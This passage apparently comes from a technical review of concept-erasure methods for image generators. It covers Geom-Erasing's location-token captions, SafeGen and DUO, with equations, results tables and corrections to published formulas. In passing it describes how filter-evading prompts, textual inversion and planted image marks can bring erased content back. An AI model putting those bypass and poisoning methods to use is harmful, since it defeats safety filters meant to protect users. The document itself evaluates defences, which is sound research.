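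Fuchi and Takagi also put the altered encoder into two other models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a community model called DreamShaper, and the erasure carried over. Anyone who puts the public encoder back will undo the erasure, because the denoiser has not changed.

This method still needs a name for the concept. The user could learn one by textual inversion, but the captions would have to include it. If the forget set contained watermarked sofas captioned only "a photo of a sofa", training would damage the encoding of "sofa".

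### Prompts that do not contain the word

Both methods change what happens when a prompt contains the target word, but an implicit concept appears when the prompt does not contain it. For the text encoder, the consequence is easy to derive. Fuchi and Takagi want other prompts to keep their meaning. Suppose that they succeed perfectly, so that the new encoder $c_{\phi'}$ gives the same result as the old one for a prompt $y$ such as "a sofa by a window":

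$$c_{\phi'}(y) = c_\phi(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\phi'}(y)) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\phi(y))$$

If the empty prompt's encoding is also unchanged, the unconditional prediction stays the same, and the model generates exactly the same sofa and watermark from the same starting noise. A method that protects other prompts more successfully can therefore do less to erase an implicit concept.

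Forget-Me-Not changes the denoiser's weights, so some of the effect could carry over to other prompts. But its attention loss covers only the attention weights on the target word, which the sofa prompt doesn't contain. The loss also excludes the self-attention layers, which don't use the text.

Liu and colleagues measured the side effects of erasure when they compared their method, Geom-Erasing, with Forget-Me-Not. On the original Stable Diffusion, Forget-Me-Not reduced the share of images with watermarks from 11.13% to 10.83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance even with ten thousand images. FID rose from 9.05 to 10.05. On features that they had planted by fine-tuning, Forget-Me-Not did no better than no erasure. Their attention map also shows that it missed the watermark's location. They did not include the other two image-based methods in the comparison.

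A learned word might be more useful in a different kind of eraser, such as Gandikota and colleagues' ESD. If textual inversion found a word vector that reliably produced watermarks, ESD could in theory use it to make watermarks rarer, but the effect would still have to carry over to prompts without the learned word.

Forget-Me-Not can help with implicit concepts that are triggered by a particular word in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that "a photo of mango" consistently produced dogs, probably because many people name their dogs Mango and post pictures of them. Negative prompts did not solve the problem, since Mango is a popular name for cats too. Forget-Me-Not broke the link between the prompt and the pets, and the model generated the fruit again. Similarly, after erasing Daniel Craig, the model produced other actors for "James Bond". This kind of correction requires knowing which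 word is responsible, but watermarks appear with prompts for furniture, portraits and much else, so there is no single word to correct.

Blocking one way of generating a concept may not be enough, even when the concept has a name. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) reports that models can still generate high-quality pictures of an erased concept from suitable starting noise.

### Picking out faces from a generator without prompts

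*Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (Moon, Cho and Kim, 2023) studies generators that have no text input. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Once trained, either can turn a list of random numbers, the latent vector $z$, into a new picture. Each model in the study generated only handwritten digits or only faces.

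The user looks through generated pictures and selects those with the unwanted feature, for example a fringe. The program averages the latent vectors of the selected pictures, subtracts the average of the rest, and scales the result to length one. This gives a direction $z_e$ that represents the feature. The score $s(z) = z_e^T z$ measures how far a latent vector $z$ lies along that direction. The program treats a picture as having the feature if its score is at least $t$, a threshold it sets from the average scores of the two groups.

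A frozen copy $f$ of the generator then supplies training targets for the new generator $g$. If the score is below $t$, the target is the original picture. Otherwise, the program moves the latent vector back to the threshold and uses the picture found there:

$$\hat z = z - (s(z)-t)\,z_e$$

$$L = \begin{cases}\|g(z)-f(z)\|_1 & s(z)<t\\[4pt] \alpha\,\big[\|g(z)-f(\hat z)\|_1 + 1 - \text{MS-SSIM}(g(z),f(\hat z))\big] & s(z)\ge t\end{cases}$$

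MS-SSIM measures how similar two pictures are in brightness, contrast and structure. Moon and colleagues include it because comparing pixels alone makes pictures blurry. The factor $\alpha$ controls how much weight erasure gets. The image $f(\hat z)$, which the generator makes itself, serves as a counterpart, ideally showing the same face without the fringe. The training updates the generator's weights and needs neither a name for the concept nor the original training data.

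In the main experiments, a classifier, rather than a user, sorted 5,000 generated faces. In one GAN, the share of faces with a fringe fell from 6.74% to 0.42%, slightly below the 0.49% for a model trained without such faces. In another GAN, the share with glasses fell from 6.16% to 0.19%, while FID rose from 20.86 to 23.86. The same classifiers sorted the examples and measured the results, so their mistakes could affect both.

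Moon and colleagues also checked their method in a study with 13 graduate students. Each student marked the glasses in 500 generated faces, which took about five minutes, and the researchers used those choices to erase glasses from a copy of the generator. The students then looked at 500 new pictures, drawn at random from the original generator and the edited copy. On average, they found glasses in about 48 pictures from the original and about three from the edited copy. They saw no clear difference in quality.

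Removing the glasses without changing anything else was harder. The students compared pictures made from the same latent vector and judged that nothing else had changed in 45% of cases, one or two other features had changed in 43%, and more had changed in the rest. Moon and colleagues attribute these extra changes to age. Most of the people with glasses in the training photographs were older, so the average difference between the two groups included signs of age as well as glasses. Selecting more faces would not remove this bias if the generator links glasses with age.

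The erased generator could also still draw the feature. In a separate test with fringes, Moon and colleagues used a classifier to search for small changes to the latent vectors that would bring the fringe back. The search raised the share of faces with a fringe from 0.96% to 5.54%, above the original model's 3.54% without a search. The same search raised the original model's share to 14.28%, so the erasure did make fringes harder to obtain.

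Moon and colleagues suggest that their method would work for any generator with a latent space, but they tested it only on GANs and VAEs. It would be harder to apply to Stable Diffusion, whose pictures depend on the prompt as well as on the starting noise, a grid of 16,384 numbers. Subtracting the average starting noise of clean pictures from that of watermarked ones may not give a direction related to watermarks.

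## Geom-Erasing and the planted-feature datasets, 2023 to 2024

Geom-Erasing, which Liu and colleagues propose for implicit concepts, starts with a classifier or detector that finds the unwanted feature, as Moon and colleagues' work on faces did. But it then adds the feature's name and position to the captions of the pictures that have it and trains Stable Diffusion on the result, so that the model learns to connect the feature with the added words. If a prompt leaves out those words, the picture should not have the feature.

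The first version of *GEOM-ERASING* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covered only fine-tuning on contaminated pictures. In the version for the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), Liu and colleagues also tried to remove watermarks and unsafe content from the original Stable Diffusion.

### Three contaminated datasets

Nobody knows exactly how many of Stable Diffusion's original training pictures had watermarks. Liu and colleagues therefore built training sets in which they controlled or knew the share of pictures with the feature. Together these form the Implicit Concept Dataset (ICD):

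| Part | Training pictures | Share with the feature | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-QR | about 640 Pokémon drawings | 25% | an object detector trained on QR codes |
| ICD-Watermark | 160,000 photographs from CC12M | 50% | LAION's watermark classifier |
| ICD-Text | 1 million pictures from LAION | 100% | PP-OCRv3, a text reader |

Only the QR codes were planted. According to the paper's supplement, Liu and colleagues pasted real codes at random positions, sometimes on top of the creature. Each code was a quarter to half as wide as the drawing, so it covered 6% to 25% of the area. The supplement gives the total as 802 drawings, a fifth of them for testing, while the main paper gives 833. The watermarks were already in the photographs, and the researchers found them by running LAION's classifier over CC12M with a confidence threshold of 0.9. The pictures with text come from LAION-Glyph,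 an existing collection of pictures that all contain lettering.

Each part has a separate test set without the feature. Its captions serve as prompts and its pictures as the reference for FID. The QR test set has only about 160 drawings, far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 numbers reliably, so the FID values for QR codes allow only rough comparisons between methods.

### Writing the feature into the caption

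The detector returns a confidence $p$ and a box around the feature. It can be any program that does this, because Geom-Erasing uses only its output and never its internal weights. If $p$ is below a threshold $t$, the caption $y$ stays as it is. Otherwise the program appends the feature's name $y_{im}$, such as "watermark", and a list of location tokens:

$$y' = \begin{cases} y & p < t \\ y \oplus y_{im} \oplus \langle l_{m,n} \rangle & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

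The symbol $\oplus$ means joining texts. To make the location tokens, the program lays a grid over the picture and gives each square its own new token, $l_{m,n}$, with a trainable vector. The caption lists the tokens for the squares that the feature covers.

Take a photograph of a sofa, 256 by 256 pixels, with a watermark across the middle. On a 32 by 32 grid each square is 8 pixels wide. Suppose the detector's box runs from the point (60, 114) to the point (200, 142). The program rounds the box outwards to whole squares:

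$$A^1 = \lfloor 60/8 \rfloor = 7, \quad A^2 = \lceil 200/8 \rceil = 25, \quad B^1 = \lfloor 114/8 \rfloor = 14, \quad B^2 = \lceil 142/8 \rceil = 18$$

The watermark then covers $K = (25-7)(18-14) = 72$ of the grid's $T = 1{,}024$ squares, or 7% of the picture. The caption "a grey sofa by a window" becomes "a grey sofa by a window watermark", followed by 72 location tokens. (The paper's index ranges are slightly off. Read literally, the caption formula would list 95 squares for this box and the weight formula below would cover 51, but $K$ comes to 72.)

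The watermark experiments also use 72 location tokens by default. Liu and colleagues rank the squares by the detector's confidence and keep the top 72. Stable Diffusion's text encoder has 77 positions, and the start and end markers, the word "watermark" and the 72 location tokens take up at least 75 of them, leaving at most two for the rest of the prompt. Liu and colleagues must have either lengthened the encoder's input or let it cut off the end of the list. A QR code half as wide as the drawing would need at least 256 tokens on the same grid.

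With an 8 by 8 grid and four squares per watermark, the fine-tuned model put watermarks in 18.26% of its pictures. The rate fell to 15.45% with a 16 by 16 grid and 16 squares, and to 12.64% with a 32 by 32 grid and 64 squares. It rose to 16.47% with a 64 by 64 grid and 150 squares, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a very long list dilutes the original caption. On the 32 by 32 grid, going from 64 to 72 squares cut the rate from 12.64% to 7.36%, but going from 72 to 80 barely changed it. It is hard to see why the first eight extra squares would matter so much more than the next eight, so part of the drop may be chance variation between training runs.

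### A weight that points the wrong way

The training loss is the usual squared error, except that each grid square has its own weight. Liu and colleagues explain that they give the feature's squares a smaller weight, so that the model concentrates on learning the clean parts of the picture. Their Equation 5 sets the weights:

$$w_{m,n} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{T}{K+\alpha(T-K)} & \text{inside the feature's box} \\[10pt] \dfrac{\alpha T}{K+\alpha(T-K)} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

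They tested $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For the sofa, with $K = 72$ and $T = 1{,}024$, the formula gives:

| $\alpha$ | Weight on the watermark | Weight elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

The watermark's squares get more weight than the rest for all three values, up to four times as much. The formula would match the text's description only if $\alpha$ were above 1. Both the first version of the paper and the ECCV version contain this error.

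The two cases may have been swapped by accident, but swapping them back would not fix the equation. The weights should add up to $T$, and as printed they do. For $\alpha = 0.25$, 72 squares at 3.30 and 952 squares at 0.83 make 1,024. After a swap they would add up to about 3,200. To match the text, the equation would also need a different denominator, $\alpha K + (T-K)$, which would give the watermark a weight of 0.26 and everything else 1.06. The code the researchers ran may have used either rule.

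The choice probably makes little difference to how many watermarks remain. With a weighted squared error, the best possible prediction for a square is a weighted average over the training pictures that fit the noisy input and the caption:

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\epsilon \mid z_t, y']}{\mathbb{E}[w \mid z_t, y']}$$

If the caption lists the watermark's squares exactly, all pictures with that caption have the same weight at a given square. The weight then cancels, whatever its size. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, so the weights can still influence which areas it learns best.

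The measurements agree with this. Adding the weights to the full method changed the watermark rate from 7.36% to 7.23% and improved FID from 6.81 to 6.42. The weights should have had a large effect when used alone with ordinary captions, because the caption no longer determines them. Where the probability of a watermark was 50%, the printed formula at $\alpha = 0.25$ would train the model toward a probability of 80%, and the rule in the text would train it toward 20%. The measured rate went from 30.40% to 29.38%, which matches neither.

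Liu and colleagues also tried the weight $(1-p_i)^\alpha$, which shrinks as $p_i$, the detector's confidence that there is a watermark, rises. It gave slightly better FID but left watermarks in more than 9% of the pictures.

### Sampling without the feature

In the first version of the paper, sampling from the trained model uses only an ordinary prompt that omits the feature's name and the location tokens. The ECCV version also puts them in the negative prompt, so the guidance formula subtracts a prediction that should contain the feature.

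The user cannot know in advance where a watermark would appear, so the location tokens in the negative prompt come from squares spread evenly over the grid or picked at random. Liu and colleagues compared the options on a model that they had fine-tuned with the watermark data:

| Negative prompt | Pictures with watermarks | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.23% | 6.42 |
| "watermark" | 7.03% | 6.15 |
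| "watermark" and evenly spaced locations | 5.02% | 6.99 |
| "watermark" and random locations | 4.98% | 7.12 |

Including the locations removed about two more watermarks per hundred pictures but made FID worse, and the researchers leave the reason for future work. FID may have worsened because telling the model to avoid a watermark in dozens of places at once also makes it avoid other things that belong there.

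The attention maps suggest why the negative prompt works better here, though the evidence is a single example. In it, Liu and colleagues found that attention to the word "watermark" covered the watermark after their training, but missed it in the original model and after Forget-Me-Not.

### Results after fine-tuning on contaminated data

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 15,000 steps on the drawings and 20,000 steps on each of the two larger sets. The baselines are models fine-tuned with the original captions, to which the researchers then applied one of the word-based erasers. Geom-Erasing trained for equally long with the altered captions and updated all of the denoiser's weights. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which the detector found the feature, with FID in brackets:

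| Method | QR codes | Watermarks | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.59% (65.82) | 30.40% (7.59) | 71.84% (54.23) |
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 17.64% (90.97) | 28.98% (7.64) | 38.08% (60.56) |
| Forget-Me-Not | 80.42% (71.76) | 30.76% (7.79) | 74.75% (57.38) |
| Negative prompt | 59.64% (69.31) | 27.71% (7.54) | 65.63% (52.13) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), strong | 70.25% (80.05) | 32.56% (8.56) | 66.08% (55.36) |
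| Geom-Erasing | 5.38% (41.41) | 5.02% (6.99) | 13.48% (38.74) |

Geom-Erasing has the lowest feature rate and the best FID in every column. The differences in feature rate are far too large to be due to chance, even with a small test set.

ESD reduced QR codes and text considerably, but watermarks only slightly. Liu and colleagues think this is because ESD trains a model to move away from its own earlier pictures, whether or not they show the target. When three quarters of those pictures contain a QR code, the model also moves away from QR codes. Image quality worsened substantially, with FID rising from 65.82 to 90.97, and the researchers show examples in which ESD removed other content too.

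The figures for QR codes and text in the ECCV version are identical to those in the first version, which used no negative prompt, so they almost certainly come from the altered captions alone. The watermark figure changed from 7.24% to 5.02%, which is the result for evenly spaced locations in the negative prompt.

The comparison is also uneven, because the word-based erasers used only a single word, while Geom-Erasing used a detector's output for every training picture. For the QR codes, it used the true positions, which the researchers knew because they had pasted the codes in themselves. A user with that much information could more simply discard the pictures that the detector flags.

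### Beside a model trained on clean pictures

Liu and colleagues ran a version of this comparison for watermarks. They fine-tuned a model on pictures without watermarks and set it beside models that learned from the contaminated set with different parts of Geom-Erasing:

| Training | Pictures with watermarks | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated data, original captions | 30.40% | 7.59 |
| Name added | 17.04% | 7.06 |
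| Locations added, without the name | 11.18% | 6.97 |
| Name and locations added | 7.36% | 6.81 |
| Name, locations and loss weights | 7.23% | 6.42 |
| Clean data | 7.13% | 6.93 |

Captions with both the name and the locations lowered the rate almost to that of clean data. The locations helped more than the name. A single word has to stand for watermarks of every size in every position, so it leaves the mark's position uncertain for the denoiser. The location tokens remove most of that uncertainty.

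For this dataset, Geom-Erasing was about as good as having no watermarks in the data, but the clean set used for comparison had as many pictures as the contaminated one. Discarding the marked half would leave 80,000 photographs instead of 160,000, which might or might not make FID worse. Discarding the marked Pokémon drawings would leave about 480 of 640. Neither version of the paper gives results for training on only the unmarked images, although this is the obvious alternative for anyone who has a detector.

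The text dataset is a stronger case for the method because every picture in it contains text, so discarding them would leave nothing to train on. Even so, the fine-tuned model produced text in only 13.48% of its pictures. Because it was fine-tuned only on pictures with text, it must have combined what it learned about the new pictures with the original model's ability to draw things without text.

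Geom-Erasing with location tokens in the negative prompt scored 5.02%, below the clean-data figure of 7.13%. That gap would be surprising if all of the 7.13% were false alarms. Either some of them were real watermarks left over from Stable Diffusion's original training, or the negative prompt also removed harmless details that the classifier mistakes for watermarks. The rise in FID is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

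### Why a quarter of the drawings became three quarters of the output

After ordinary fine-tuning on drawings, 25% of which had a QR code, the model drew codes in 74.59% of its pictures. With the other two datasets, the feature was less common in the model's pictures than in the training images. Watermarks fell from 50% to 30.40%, and text fell from 100% to 71.84%.

False alarms cannot explain the 74.59%, because the same detector found codes in only 5.38% of the drawings generated in the same style after Geom-Erasing.

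Overtraining is a more promising explanation. The model was trained for 15,000 steps on about 640 drawings and 20,000 steps on 160,000 photographs. If the batches were the same size, each drawing was used nearly 190 times as often as each photograph. The survey *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024) describes experiments in which extra passes through the data made Stable Diffusion copy more, much as duplicate pictures do. According to *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), copying also starts after fewer steps when the dataset is small. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes copying to small datasets and uninformative captions, and the Pokémon captions don't mention the codes. But a model that copied its training drawings perfectly would draw codes a quarter of the time.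 Overtraining can explain why the codes were clear enough to detect, but something else must have made them more common than that.

That something may be guidance. If sampling follows the guidance formula exactly, and the presence of a code is independent of the rest of the picture, the odds of a code become

$$o_{\text{guided}} = o_c \left(\frac{o_c}{o_\varnothing}\right)^{w}$$

where $o_c$ is the odds with the caption and $o_\varnothing$ the odds with the empty prompt. Suppose that the fine-tuned model had learned the correct rate of 25% for captions but drew codes only 19% of the time for the empty prompt. At $w = 6.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, guidance would raise the rate to about 77%. A gap of that kind could easily arise if the fine-tuning program rarely used empty captions, because the unconditional prediction would then change less than the captioned one.

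Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, observed a similar increase. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of ten kinds of object, after pasting a small mark onto 10% of the pictures in nine of the classes and changing those captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". With classes of roughly equal size, the share of marked pictures among those with the garbage truck caption was

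$$\frac{0.1 \times 9}{0.1 \times 9 + 1} \approx 47\%$$

The model then put the mark on 73.4% of the pictures it made from that caption. Stronger guidance made the increase larger. The captions in this experiment were wrong, unlike those of the Pokémon drawings, but Pan and colleagues also found an increase in a variant with correct captions.

Planted marks are not always more common in the output than in the training pictures, though. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the newer Stable Diffusion XL on pictures with logos that the captions did not mention. When 25% of the training pictures had logos, so did 10.5% of the output for one dataset and 14.25% for another. When every training picture had a logo, the rates were 45% and about 40%. These logos blended into the scene, and the detector may have missed some that the model drew imperfectly. A QR code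 that fills up to a quarter of a cartoon is much harder to miss. Jang and colleagues also trained a small set of additional weights instead of the whole denoiser, which may have limited how much the model learned.

Most likely, the model learned to draw clear codes from many passes over a few drawings, and guidance then made the codes more frequent. Generating pictures from the same model without guidance would test this, because the rate should then fall back towards 25%.

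### How wrong the detector can be

To test what happens when the detector reports the wrong place, Liu and colleagues added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the row and column numbers in the location tokens. They measured the error by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the true and reported regions divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for a perfect match. The watermark rate stayed low until the IoU reached about 0.4, and rose once the IoU fell below that. The number of added tokens was the same throughout, so this also shows that the positions themselves matter.

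The watermark is narrow, so even a small position error can lower the IoU to 0.4. Moving the sofa's 18 by 4 block of squares one square horizontally and one vertically leaves 51 squares in common out of 93, an IoU of 0.55. Moving it two squares each way lowers the IoU to 0.29. The method therefore tolerated errors of between one and two squares, or roughly 8 to 16 pixels.

The noise test does not cover watermarks that the detector misses. Suppose half of the training pictures have a watermark and the detector misses a fifth of those. Out of every 100 pictures, 50 are clean, 40 have a watermark and an altered caption, and 10 have a watermark and an ordinary caption. One in six pictures with an ordinary caption then has a watermark, so the model can again learn to associate ordinary captions with watermarks.

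The watermark dataset could not reveal this problem. The same classifier supplied the captions and chose which pictures counted as marked, so by that definition it missed none. If the clean half consists of every picture that scored below the strict threshold of 0.9, it probably contains some real watermarks.

For each feature, Liu and colleagues used the same detector to label the training pictures and to score the output. They used a QR code detector, PP-OCRv3 for text, and LAION's classifier for watermarks. If a detector misses faint watermarks, the pictures containing them keep their ordinary captions, the model continues to draw such watermarks, and the final count misses them too. A second detector not used in training, or a few hundred pictures checked by hand, would give a better estimate of what remains. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on specialised detectors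 and suggest replacing them with more general ways of locating things in pictures. Erasing an exact hairstyle or a private person's face would first require a detector for it.

### Erasing from the original Stable Diffusion

To apply Geom-Erasing to the original model, Liu and colleagues collected 5,000 prompts that led Stable Diffusion to draw watermarks, generated the pictures, and located the watermarks with LAION's classifier. They then trained only the vectors of the added tokens, keeping the model's weights fixed, and put the learned tokens in the negative prompt. The training is close to the textual inversion of Gal and colleagues, but it learns dozens of words instead of one.

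The share of pictures with watermarks fell from 11.13% to 7.31%, and FID improved from 9.05 to 8.34. None of the word-based methods had brought the share below 9.92%. The model trained on clean data scored 7.13%, so much of the remaining 7.31% may be false alarms.

For unsafe content, Liu and colleagues generated 47,030 images from the I2P prompts and checked each one with NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet could locate nudity within an image. For the other six categories, such as violence and hate, they had no positions, so they trained only the tokens for the feature's presence and did not use the geometric part of Geom-Erasing.

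The overall share of unsafe images fell from 39% to 9%. Sexual content went from 30% to 5%, self-harm from 40% to 6%, and shocking images from 51% to 15%. The worst of 25 random prompts would still be expected to give unsafe images 63% of the time, down from 97%.

Liu and colleagues describe the 9% as the best result so far on I2P. Their table compares it with 13% for SLD's strong setting, but Schramowski and colleagues had already reported 9% for an even stronger setting, which somewhat reduced image quality. Given Q16's false alarms, 9% is also about as low as the classifiers can measure. The 47,030 images are exactly ten for each of the benchmark's 4,703 prompts, and Liu and colleagues do not mention holding out any prompts for testing, so the tokens may have been fitted to the same prompts used to compute the score. I2P has remained a common test for this purpose. *Orthogonal Concept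 Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it with NudeNet to measure what it calls implicit concept erasure, with nudity as the example.

In this setting, Geom-Erasing does not remove anything from the model. The denoiser and the text encoder's other vectors are unchanged, so without the negative prompt the model generates the same pictures as the original, and the watermark rate returns to 11.13%. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the negative prompt to every request, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out as easily as the filters that concept erasure was meant to replace.

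Fine-tuning on contaminated data gives a more lasting result, because it changes the weights, and plain prompts then produce few watermarks even without a negative prompt. But the training teaches the model to draw a watermark in the squares that the caption lists, so a prompt that includes the name and the location tokens should bring the watermark back, probably in the requested place.

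## Training on images instead of words, 2024 to 2025

Geom-Erasing finds the unwanted feature with a detector, but it still teaches the model to link that feature to words. In 2024 and 2025, three research groups published erasers that train the denoiser directly on pictures of the target. SafeGen removes nudity, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO) removes nudity or violence, and Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores (SISS) removes individual training pictures that a model has memorised. None of the groups tried to erase watermarks or anything else that lacks a usable name, so how well the methods would work on such targets can only be inferred from how they operate.

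### Nude pictures and mosaics

Word-based erasers for nudity rely on a list of forbidden words, which users can get round with the names of adult film actors or with nonsense strings found by a search program called SneakyPrompt. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Li, Xu and colleagues cited earlier, set out to avoid this weakness in *SafeGen*. Nobody can list in advance every prompt that gets round the forbidden words, but the pictures these prompts produce look much alike.

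SafeGen therefore trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 100 image triplets. Each contains a nude photograph, a copy in which another neural network has covered the nudity with a thick mosaic, and an unrelated everyday photograph of people. The mosaic copy is a crude counterpart image, and the everyday photographs are the retain set.

Write $z^n$, $z^m$ and $z^b$ for the latents of the nude, mosaic and everyday pictures. Training adds noise $\epsilon$ to the nude latent and runs the denoiser with an empty prompt. If the denoiser predicted exactly $\epsilon$, subtracting the noise would give back the nude picture. To arrive at the mosaic picture instead, it has to predict the noise plus a scaled difference between the two pictures:

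$$L_m = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(z^n_t,\varnothing) - \Big[\epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}(z^n - z^m)\Big]\Big\|^2$$

For the everyday photographs, the target is the ordinary one:

$$L_p = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z^b_t,\varnothing) - \epsilon\|^2$$

Training minimises $0.1\,L_m + 0.9\,L_p$ over 1,000 updates. Where the nude picture and its mosaic copy agree, $z^n - z^m$ is close to zero and the denoiser's target is the usual one, so the loss mainly changes the nude areas. The published $L_m$ sums the noise from every step and, read literally, compares that sum with the prediction at a single step. The version above applies the same idea to one step.

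### Why the self-attention layers

SafeGen trains only the self-attention layers, which don't use the text, so Li and colleagues could train them on pictures alone. Convolutional layers don't use the text either, but each one processes only a small neighbourhood. Self-attention compares every position with every other, so it should be better at locating a body. In their experiments, training only the self-attention layers also worked better than training everything that doesn't depend on text. SafeGen leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, which helps preserve the effect of other prompts.

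It is less obvious why training with an empty prompt should change the pictures people get from real prompts. Li and colleagues point out that the guidance formula includes the unconditional prediction, and they show that altering this prediction alone changes pictures drastically. But the formula gives the unconditional prediction a weight of $-w$ and the prediction with the prompt a weight of $1+w$.

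If training moved only the unconditional prediction, by an amount $d$ towards the mosaic, the combined prediction would move by $-wd$. That is away from the mosaic and, at the usual $w = 6.5$, six and a half times as far. If both predictions move by $d$, the combined one moves by $(1+w)d - wd = d$, as intended. SafeGen must therefore work mostly because the prediction with a prompt uses the same self-attention weights. An eraser for implicit concepts also needs changes trained without a prompt to carry over to the prediction with one.

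### How much nudity SafeGen removed

Li and colleagues counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found in the generated pictures, and reported how far the count fell compared with unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | SneakyPrompt, real words | SneakyPrompt, invented words | I2P, sexual prompts | Captions of pornographic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 64.9% | 54.1% | 47.5% | 66.4% |
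| ESD | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 74.4% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 81.8% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% |

With the captions, the count fell from 4,533 to 27. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which, like version 2.0, was trained on filtered images, still did worse than SafeGen with 100 triplets.

SafeGen's headline figure of 98.2% is doubtful. Another table in the paper lists 92.8% for SafeGen alone on the same kind of prompt, and 98.2% for SafeGen combined with SLD's strongest setting. ESD and SLD have identical figures in both tables, which suggests the headline figure belongs to the combination. A third table, from a test with one picture per prompt, lists 99.0% for SafeGen alone. The real figure is probably between 93% and 99%.

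*SafeGuider* (2025) reports lower removal rates for SafeGen than the original paper, ranging from 58.58% to 92.31% on adversarial prompts. It presents a competing defence and uses different prompts, but a gap this large means the original results may not carry over to every attack.

SafeGen had little effect on ordinary pictures. On 25,000 captions of everyday scenes, FID went from 20.05 to 20.31, about the same as for ESD, and the CLIP score went from 24.56 to 24.33. In a study by Li and colleagues, 82 adults judged that SafeGen had wrongly obscured fewer than 1.4% of 1,500 harmless pictures.

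The same participants looked at 100 pictures made from adversarial prompts and judged 0.07% of SafeGen's to be explicit. When Li and colleagues instead used the tool that had made the training data to put a mosaic over the nudity in unmodified pictures, participants judged 45.83% explicit. SafeGen evidently learned to do more than its examples showed. Participants also rated its pictures as almost completely unrelated to the sexual prompts, so it probably spoils most of the image instead of covering only the body.

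Because of this strength, SafeGen can also obscure pictures such as those of nude sculptures, which Li and colleagues call over-censorship. They report that adding pictures of sculptures and of men in beach shorts to the everyday photographs helped the model tell such pictures apart from explicit ones. They also caution that nudity and sexual explicitness are different. Word-based methods often added clothes to the people in a picture, which lowered NudeNet's count, but participants still found many of those pictures explicit.

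### What a pair of pictures adds

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) pairs unsafe images with safe counterparts because an unsafe image alone is an ambiguous target. In its example, a picture of a naked woman in a forest shows nudity, but also a woman, a forest and the general look of a photograph. Training the model away from the whole picture can make it worse at generating all of these. Adding an image of the same woman in the same forest, wearing clothes, resolves the ambiguity.

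Park and colleagues used an editing technique called SDEdit to make 256 pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They generated each unsafe picture from the prompt "naked", added noise until it was three quarters of the way to pure noise, and then removed the noise with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt. The noise destroys the details but leaves the coarse layout, so the safe picture resembles the unsafe one. Simply generating a new picture with "dressed" in place of "naked" would also change the person and the background. If NudeNet found no nudity in the unsafe picture, or still found some in the safe one, they generated it again.

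The loss comes from direct preference optimization, a technique for training language models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Here the safe picture always counts as the preferred one. Write $z^+$ for the safe latent and $z^-$ for the unsafe one, and let $\phi$ be a frozen copy of the original model. The quantity $D$ measures how much worse the new model has become at denoising a picture:

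$$D^{\pm} = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^{\pm}_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\phi(z^{\pm}_t,t)\|^2$$

$$L = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\beta(D^+ - D^-)}\big) + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_T) - \epsilon_\phi(z_T)\|^2$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the unsafe picture relative to the safe one. (The published formula has a wrong sign in $D^-$ and another in front of the second term. Both are corrected here to match the paper's explanation.)

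The gradient makes the advantage of a pair visible. At the start of training both $D$ values are zero, and the first term changes the weights in the direction

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^+_t,t)\|^2 - \nabla\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z^-_t,t)\|^2\big]$$

If the two pictures were identical and had the same noise, the bracket would be zero and nothing would change. The forest looks nearly the same in both, so its contributions mostly cancel, leaving those from the body and the clothes. With only the unsafe picture, only the second gradient would remain, and it would include contributions from everything in the picture, including the forest.

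The updates also shrink once $D^-$ is well above $D^+$, so a pair the model has learned stops affecting it. But the first term, the preference loss, depends only on the difference between $D^-$ and $D^+$, so it can keep falling while the model gets worse at both pictures. This may be why Park and colleagues found that the preference loss alone did not preserve the model well enough. Their second term makes the new model match the original's output on pure noise, $z_T$, which contains no trace of the unsafe picture, so the match does not protect that picture. Without this term, their strongest erasures made everyday scenes unrecognisable.

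### DUO under attack

Park and colleagues trained DUO as a small set of additional weights for Stable Diffusion 1.4, without changing the cross-attention layers. They tested it against three attacks: SneakyPrompt; Ring-A-Bell, which searches for odd prompts whose encodings lie close to those of unsafe ones; and Concept Inversion, which uses textual inversion on the erased model to learn a new word that brings nudity back. DUO blocked nudity in nearly 90% or more of cases under each attack, while the word-based erasers were much easier to bypass at similar image quality.

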